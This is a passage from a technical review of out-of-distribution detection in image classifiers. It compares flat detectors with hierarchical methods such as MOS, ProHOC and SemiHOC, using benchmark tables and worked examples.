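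They tested nine detectors on 13 CNNs. The table shows the average AUROC, in per cent, for five of the detectors. In the first two columns, the known images are ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the last column, they are paintings, toys and similar depictions of known classes from ImageNet-R.

| Detector | New classes from another source | New classes from ImageNet | New classes against known ones in a new style |
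|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Highest class score | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |

The newer detectors beat MSP by up to 5.5 points on images from another source, but none of the nine beat it by even one point on images from ImageNet. The last column shows that all five were more likely to flag a known object in a new style than a photograph of an unknown object. MSP was the least sensitive to style, but at 48 per cent it was no better than guessing.

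Yang and colleagues tested the detectors on a photograph of an ostrich. The detectors scored it as more familiar than 99 per cent of the unknown images. When the researchers zoomed in, the network still classified the photograph as an ostrich with 98 per cent confidence, but one detector, ViM, scored it as more familiar than only 62 per cent of the unknown images. The researchers also tested the detectors on networks with random weights, which have no known classes because they are untrained. The detectors still tended to flag blurred pictures as unknown and noisy ones as known.

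ImageNet-OOD cannot be used to test the case of the second furry animal because it contains no unknown animals. Yang and colleagues left out all organisms because WordNet's relations between them are unreliable. For example, WordNet's "herbivore" category does not include cattle.

*TASTE* (2026) also reports that existing detectors perform better on some kinds of change than on others. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes identifying the kind of change instead of giving only a yes-or-no answer.

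Li and colleagues trace the problem to scores such as MSP, which measure a network's confidence in its choice among known labels, not whether the object belongs to any known class. A photograph of two known objects can get a low score because both labels fit. When they compared such photographs with unknown objects from ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was only about 0.6. Detectors based on the network's class scores made the opposite error with pictures of striped surfaces, which they could not distinguish from known images even though "striped" is not an ImageNet class. This is evidence that a texture alone can be mistaken for a known object, but it does not show how often this happens with an unknown animal because of its coat.

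Training a network to make low-confidence predictions on examples of other classes improved the detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy on known objects in a changed style by over 10 per cent. Detection improved only slowly as models grew. Even with features from the largest DINOv2, a linear classifier trained on both known and unknown images fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but a non-linear classifier might reduce it.

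### When a similar colour helps detection

Something unfamiliar can be easier to detect when it shares a surface feature with a known object. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions and tested whether detectors could pick up ink marks, which were absent from the training pictures. Red ink, which resembles the colour of a lesion, was easier to detect than black, green or purple ink. With the Mahalanobis detector, AUROC was 31.5 per cent higher for red ink than for black.

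Most of the 40 detectors the researchers tested showed a similar effect. On real ink marks and colour charts, AUROC was lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones, on average by 7.1 points with feature-based detectors and 1.5 points with detectors based on the network's output. An experiment with chest X-rays suggests that the network's task causes the effect. Networks trained to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright, made bright squares easier to detect than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect.

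Anthony and colleagues found that the ink's colour mostly affected features that already vary a lot in the training data. The Mahalanobis detector gives less weight to such features. Removing the features most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors.

These results can be consistent with the example of the furry animal. The ink is added to a picture that still shows a known object, so a detector has to pick up the change. A network that has learned to respond to reddish areas may respond strongly to red ink and hardly at all to green. The rabbit, by contrast, replaces the cat, and its fur produces the network's usual response to a cat.

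## Does a category hierarchy help to detect unknown classes?

With a category hierarchy, a program can classify an unknown object more specifically, for instance as an unfamiliar kind of mammal. Whether the hierarchy also helps it detect more unknown objects depends on how much they differ from the known classes. Methods that group ImageNet's classes have become much better at rejecting plants and landscapes. But in the largest test with unknown classes closely related to the known ones, they did no better than the best detector without a hierarchy.

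### "Mammal, kind unknown"

Suppose a classifier trained only on dogs, cats, horses and trucks receives a photograph of a goat. It assigns a probability of 0.40 to "dog", 0.33 to "cat", 0.24 to "horse" and 0.03 to "truck". A detector that flags images with a maximum softmax probability (MSP) below 0.5 flags this one. If a tree groups dogs, cats and horses under "mammal", the program can also add their probabilities to get 0.97 and label the image "mammal, kind unknown".

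The tree did not help detect the goat in this example, but it made the answer more useful. *ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets a unicycle. The label "slow-moving vehicle" is more useful than "unknown object" for deciding how the car should behave.

A flat classifier can add up its probabilities in the same way and use the expected-cost rule to decide how specific to be. Suppose trucks are under "vehicle", and the cost of an answer is the number of steps in the tree between it and the truth. The expected cost is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.06 for "mammal" and 0.57 × 2 + 0.03 × 4 = 1.26 for "dog", so "mammal" is the better answer. A fair test of hierarchical training would therefore include a flat classifier that uses the tree in this way.

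None of this helps when the classifier is confident. If a rabbit's fur leads the classifier to assign "cat" a probability of 0.99, "mammal" also gets at least 0.99, and the program answers "cat". To detect the rabbit as unknown, a hierarchy would have to change what the network learns or how the detector calculates its score.

### Learning to recognise a new cat

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition*, try to find the narrowest known category that contains an unknown object. In their top-down method, every broad category has a small classifier that chooses among its branches. The program starts at the root and stops when the probabilities of the branches are too close to equal. For *K* branches, it measures this with

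*D* = Σₖ (1/*K*) ln((1/*K*) / *p*ₖ),

which is zero when all branches are equally probable. For the goat, *D* is 1.08 for the choice between mammals and vehicles, and 0.02 for the choice between dog, cat and horse. With a threshold of 0.5, the program gets past the root and stops at "mammal". Training also shows each classifier images from outside its category and teaches it to give them equal probabilities. The mammal classifier, for example, learns to be undecided about trucks.

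Another design adds an extra class, such as "new cat" or "new animal", under every broad category and then chooses among all the classes at once. No training pictures exist for these extra classes, so Lee and colleagues temporarily remove part of the tree. When "Persian cat" is removed, photographs of Persian cats serve as examples of a new cat, and when the whole cat branch is removed, they serve as examples of a new animal. A simpler variant gives some randomly chosen training pictures broader labels.

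The researchers used a ResNet-101 already trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and trained only new final layers. About 16,000 other ImageNet classes were the unknown classes. They also used an animal dataset with 40 known and 10 unknown classes, and a bird dataset with 150 known and 50 unknown classes. The table gives the percentage of images from unknown classes that each method put in exactly the right broad category, with every method adjusted to classify half of the images from known classes correctly.

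| Method | ImageNet | Animals | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, an older method adapted for the task | 10.9 | 36.8 | 40.4 |
| Moving pictures to broader labels | 15.3 | 45.7 | 38.2 |
| Removing parts of the tree | 15.7 | 50.0 | 40.8 |
| Removing parts of the tree, with top-down probabilities as input | 18.8 | 53.6 | 43.3 |

The 18.8 per cent figure is better than it looks, because the ImageNet tree has 396 broad categories. But DARTS also uses the tree, so the comparison doesn't show whether using a hierarchy detects more unknown classes than a flat detector would. The measure also combines detecting a new class with placing it in the right category, so a method that labels an unknown dog a "new animal" gets no credit for detecting that it is new.

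### Groups with a class for "others"

Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, compare their method directly with flat detectors. They divide the 1,000 ImageNet classes into eight groups, including animals, plants and artifacts, and add a class called "others" to each. A separate softmax runs within each group. During training, a picture of a dog counts as a dog in the animal group and as "others" in the remaining seven, so every picture also teaches seven groups what does not belong to them. The score for a new image is the lowest "others" probability in any group,

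*u*(*x*) = minₖ *p*ₖ(others),

and the detector flags the image if this is high.

Suppose there are only two groups, mammals and vehicles. A cactus might get an "others" probability of 0.95 in the first and 0.90 in the second. Its score is the minimum, 0.90, so the detector flags it as unknown. A goat might get 0.05 among the mammals and 0.95 among the vehicles, so its score is 0.05 and the detector treats it as known. The method should therefore work best on objects that resemble none of the groups.

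Huang and Li tested it on 110 kinds of plant that ImageNet lacks, on two sets of mostly natural scenes and on a set of textures. All the detectors used the same frozen network with a newly trained final layer. The table gives the percentage of unknown images that each detector classified as known (FPR95), so lower is better.

| Detector | Plants | Scenes (SUN) | Scenes (Places) | Textures | Average |
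|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, MSP | 63.7 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 77.0 |
| Flat, energy score | 64.9 | 65.3 | 73.0 | 80.9 | 71.0 |
| Flat, KL matching | 27.4 | 67.5 | 72.6 | 49.7 | 54.3 |
| Eight random groups | 47.5 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 65.3 | 68.3 |
| Eight groups by similarity of features | 41.1 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 64.6 | 58.8 |
| Eight groups from WordNet | 9.3 | 40.6 | 49.5 | 60.4 | 40.0 |

KL matching compares an image's whole list of class probabilities with the typical list for each class. The WordNet groups beat KL matching by 14 points on average and MSP by 37 points. Accuracy on the known classes was almost unchanged, at 75.16 per cent against 75.20 for the flat network. On textures, KL matching did better than the WordNet groups.

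The random groups lowered the average from 77.0 to 68.3, so about 9 points of the 37-point gain come from splitting the classes and adding "others". The remaining 28 points depend on which classes are grouped together. This is the best evidence here that meaningful categories can improve detection, but the groups also differed in size. Each random group had 125 classes, whereas animals and manufactured objects make up about nine tenths of ImageNet, so the other WordNet groups are very small.

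A more detailed hierarchy did not help. Huang and Li followed the WordNet tree further down to form 36 groups, and the average was 42.3 per cent. With 789 groups it was 81.4 per cent, which was worse than MSP.

### Close relatives of the known classes

The unknown images in that test were plants, scenes and textures, and most look nothing like the animals and artifacts that dominate ImageNet. In *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification*, Linderman, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case, where unknown classes resemble known ones, by removing branches of different sizes from ImageNet before training. Removing a large branch near the root creates unknown classes distant from everything left in the tree, while removing a small one near the leaves creates close relatives of the known classes. They removed 74 distant classes, 101 at a medium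 distance and 54 close ones.

Linderman and colleagues' classifier, like Liu and Zhuang's aircraft classifier, makes a decision at every fork in the tree and multiplies the probabilities along the path to each class. Training also pushes the decision at each fork towards an even split for images whose class is not below that fork, much as in Lee and colleagues' top-down method. Linderman and colleagues tried several scores, including the path probability of the best class and the average entropy of the decisions along the path, which is high when the decisions are close to even splits. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for ResNet-50s they trained from scratch.

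| Detector | Close | Medium | Distant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, MSP | 74.3 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 78.0 |
| Flat, ODIN | 76.3 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| Groups with "others" (MOS) | 74.7 | 74.0 | 87.1 | 77.3 |
| Tree, path probability | 72.6 | 79.2 | 82.0 | 77.7 |
| Tree, average entropy | 63.7 | 76.6 | 84.2 | 74.2 |

ODIN is a flat detector that softens the class probabilities and slightly alters the image before measuring confidence. It had the best result both overall and on closely related classes. Huang and Li's method scored 5 points higher than ODIN on distant classes but almost 6 points lower on those at medium distance.

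Averaging may explain why average entropy does so badly on unknown classes that are closely related to known ones. Given an image of an unknown dog breed, a classifier can be nearly certain at the first nine decisions (animal, mammal, dog and so on) and split evenly between two breeds at the tenth. The last decision has an entropy of 0.69, but the average over the path is only 0.07, which is hard to distinguish from the average for a known breed.

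The hierarchy did better in a smaller version of the test with 100 ImageNet classes. On closely related unknown classes, path probability scored 79.4 per cent and MSP 72.5. But an improved version of Mahalanobis distance, which uses no tree, scored 78.1. The smaller test also had only two closely related unknown classes, too few to outweigh the 54 in the larger test.

Detectors that don't use a hierarchy also have more difficulty with unknown classes closely related to known ones. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) describes a signal based on how an image's features change from layer to layer, and adds it to existing detectors without using a category tree. Every detector improved, but the gain was 1.8 to 6.0 times as large on distant unknown images as on near ones, which resemble known classes. Networks often confidently assign near images to a plausible known class, and the features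 of those images then develop much like that class's features.

*SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026) describes a system that classifies monuments by style and detects unknown images in stages. Its filters first remove unrelated images, then check broad categories, and finally test for new classes. Dividing detection this way makes sense because images far from the known classes are easier to catch, but the last filter still has to separate new classes from similar known ones.

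### Stopping at an inner node

Linderman and colleagues also let the network answer with a broader category when its confidence in a specific class is low. Their method finds the most probable class, follows the path to it from the root, and stops before the first category whose probability is below a threshold. It sets this threshold using images of known classes, so it needs no examples of unknown ones.

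In the 100-class version, the program gave the right broad category for 73 per cent of the unknown images. Its accuracy on known classes was 74 per cent, compared with about 83 per cent when it always named a class. With a similar rule, the average distance between the answer and the correct class hardly changed for known classes, because some of the broader answers replaced wrong ones.

The 73 per cent result is encouraging, but 15 of the 17 unknown classes were distant from the known ones, so the right answer was often a very general category. The flat baseline, ODIN, could only name a class or reject the image. The experiment therefore shows that broader answers are useful, but not that a network must train on the hierarchy to give them.

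### A separate network for each level

Wallin and colleagues made part of that comparison. They trained a separate ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on the labels at each level of the tree, then combined the networks' predictions. They tested the method on 80 known and 20 unknown types of aircraft, on 721 known and 289 unknown organisms, and on an ImageNet subset with 518 known and 80 unknown classes, for which they had rearranged WordNet by appearance.

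On unknown objects, the separate network for the correct level chose the right broad category more often than the summed probabilities of a network trained only on the narrowest labels. The scores were 70.1 against 68.5 per cent for ImageNet pictures, 76.5 against 73.6 per cent for organisms, and 67.3 against 50.3 per cent for aircraft. The gain for aircraft is substantial, but on the two larger collections, summing a flat classifier's probabilities over the tree came within 3 points of the separate networks.

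In this test, the program already knew how broad the answer should be. In normal use it has to decide, and ProHOC does so by estimating the probability that an object belongs to a broad category but to none of its known members. Let *P* be the total probability of the known members and *H* the entropy of their shares of *P*. Then

*s* = *H* + (1 − *P*) and *p*(unknown member) = *s* / (*s* + *P*).

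For the goat, *P* is 0.97 and *H* is 1.08, so *s* is 1.11. The probability of an unknown kind of mammal is therefore 1.11/2.08 = 0.53, and the probability of "dog" drops to 0.40/2.08 = 0.19. The program multiplies these values by the probability of "mammal" from the network one level up and chooses the answer with the lowest expected distance from the truth.

The next table compares the full method with two others. Accuracy gives every class equal weight, and an answer for an unknown object counts as correct only if it is the narrowest known category that contains the object. The average distance is measured in steps through the tree and gives known and unknown classes equal weight.

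| Collection and method | Known classes correct (%) | Unknown classes correct (%) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset, always naming a class | 79.7 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Stopping at an inner node | 76.8 | 7.8 | 1.28 |
| ProHOC | 62.5 | 30.3 | 1.21 |
| Organisms, always naming a class | 72.4 | 0 | 1.54 |
| Stopping at an inner node | 68.1 | 8.4 | 1.28 |
| ProHOC | 57.7 | 35.6 | 0.94 |
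| Aircraft, always naming a class | 84.7 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Stopping at an inner node | 77.9 | 14.4 | 0.94 |
| ProHOC | 78.0 | 22.7 | 0.81 |

The method that stops at an inner node is Linderman and colleagues' classifier. Wallin and colleagues chose its thresholds using the test data to give it the best chance, but its results here are still far below the 73 per cent in the 100-class test. This is probably partly because the trees are more detailed and more of the unknown classes are close to known ones.

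ProHOC's answers are closer to the truth on average, but its accuracy on known classes is up to 17 points lower. This drop can overstate the harm, since a broader category is often closer to the truth than a wrong species. For known organisms, the average distance from the truth fell from 0.85 to 0.78 even though accuracy dropped.

A classifier that must always name a known class can't get an unknown object right, so its scores of zero are expected. The main comparison doesn't include a flat classifier that uses the same rule to choose between broad and narrow answers. It also doesn't report how many unknown objects ProHOC detects compared with a detector such as MSP. For aircraft, Wallin and colleagues measured detection separately within each broad category. On average, ProHOC's rule detected 52 per cent of the unknown aircraft and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the known ones.

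*Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (2025) arranges the known classes in hyperbolic space, where distances can closely match those in a tree. It tests separately how well the method detects images of unknown classes and whether it places them near related known classes.

### Learning from unknown objects

The methods described so far train only on known classes. In medicine, some rare cases are often available for training, though too few to learn each disease. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs. The known classes were 26 common skin conditions with at least 100 cases each. They treated another 199 rare conditions as outliers and split them into training, validation and test sets, with no condition in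 more than one set.

A simple approach puts all the rare training cases into one extra class. Roy and colleagues instead gave each rare condition its own class. They trained the network at two levels, to tell common conditions from rare ones and to identify the individual condition. They report that their method detected unseen rare conditions better than leading methods that also train on outliers.

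Those methods also learned from outliers, so having rare cases to train on does not by itself explain the benefit. The result supports training at two levels when some outliers are available. It doesn't show that a medical classification of skin diseases would help to detect new ones, because "common" and "rare" describe how often a disease occurs, not what kind it is, and a rare rash may look more like a common one than like another rare condition.

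*Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) starts with 10, 20 or 50 labelled pictures per known class and adds a large unlabelled collection of known and unknown classes. Its program, SemiHOC, labels these pictures itself, but only as specifically as its predicted probabilities allow. If the probabilities within a branch of the hierarchy add up to more than 0.95, it gives the picture that branch's label. The goat, with 0.97 for mammals, would become a training example of "mammal", but not of "dog" or "cat".

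As training went on, the program tended to give unknown objects labels that were too specific. Correct labels mostly appeared early and wrong ones later, so the researchers stopped adding pictures to a category once its first wave of new labels had passed.

With 20 labelled pictures per class, adding the unlabelled collection reduced the average distance from 0.76 to 0.69 on organisms, from 0.87 to 0.84 on birds, and by a similarly small amount on the ImageNet subset. The organism result was slightly better than the 0.71 from the same system trained on all the available labels for known classes. When the program chose labels for the unlabelled pictures separately at each level of the tree, the distance on organisms rose to 0.85, which is worse than without those pictures. Here, the tree helped the program benefit from the extra pictures.

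However, the unlabelled training pictures included the same unknown classes as the test pictures, so the network had already learned from examples of these classes. Wallin and colleagues leave testing on entirely new classes to future work.

### Do the gains come from better features?

A hierarchy might improve detection by making a network rely less on surface features. Wallin and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for ProHOC. A network that separates cats from dogs may use the shape of ears and tails, while one that separates breeds may use fur patterns. An unfamiliar coat would then confuse only the breed network. However, Wallin and colleagues did not test which features the networks used. Broad labels can also encourage a network to use the background, as in the earlier example of birds and sky.

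Better features are unlikely to explain the results of Lee and colleagues or of Huang and Li, because both studies kept the features frozen and trained only new final layers. A new final layer can give less weight to texture or background, but it can't add information that the features lack. Huang and Li's results also don't suggest that the network ignores textures. The WordNet groups improved on MSP by 54 points for plants but only 22 for textures, and 60 per cent of the textures still passed as known objects.

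Part of the gain more likely comes from extra supervision. Random groups also improved on MSP, probably because the "others" classes train the final layer to reject images. Ahmed and Courville's rotation task also improved detection without a hierarchy.

The number of networks also affects detection. ProHOC uses one for each level, up to 11 in the ImageNet subset. In Linderman and colleagues' larger test, combining three flat networks raised the overall AUROC of MSP from 78.0 to 79.6 per cent, above the 77.7 per cent of a single network with a tree. Some of the benefit of using several networks may therefore be unrelated to the levels they learn.

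Calculating the score differently can also change the result, even when the features stay the same. When Wallin and colleagues left *H* out of ProHOC's formula, the same networks placed 18.0 per cent of the unknown organisms correctly instead of 35.6, though they got more of the known ones right (66.1 per cent against 57.7). The output layer can also improve calibration, with or without a tree, as in Liu and Zhuang's study of skin images.

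Lee and colleagues, Huang and Li, Linderman and colleagues, and Wallin and colleagues did not measure how much their networks relied on texture or background. To test the explanation, one could train a flat and a hierarchical network of the same size on the same pictures, then show both networks an unknown animal with its own coat and with a known animal's coat. If the hierarchy reduces reliance on texture, the flat network should mistake the animal with the changed coat for a known one more often than the hierarchical network does.
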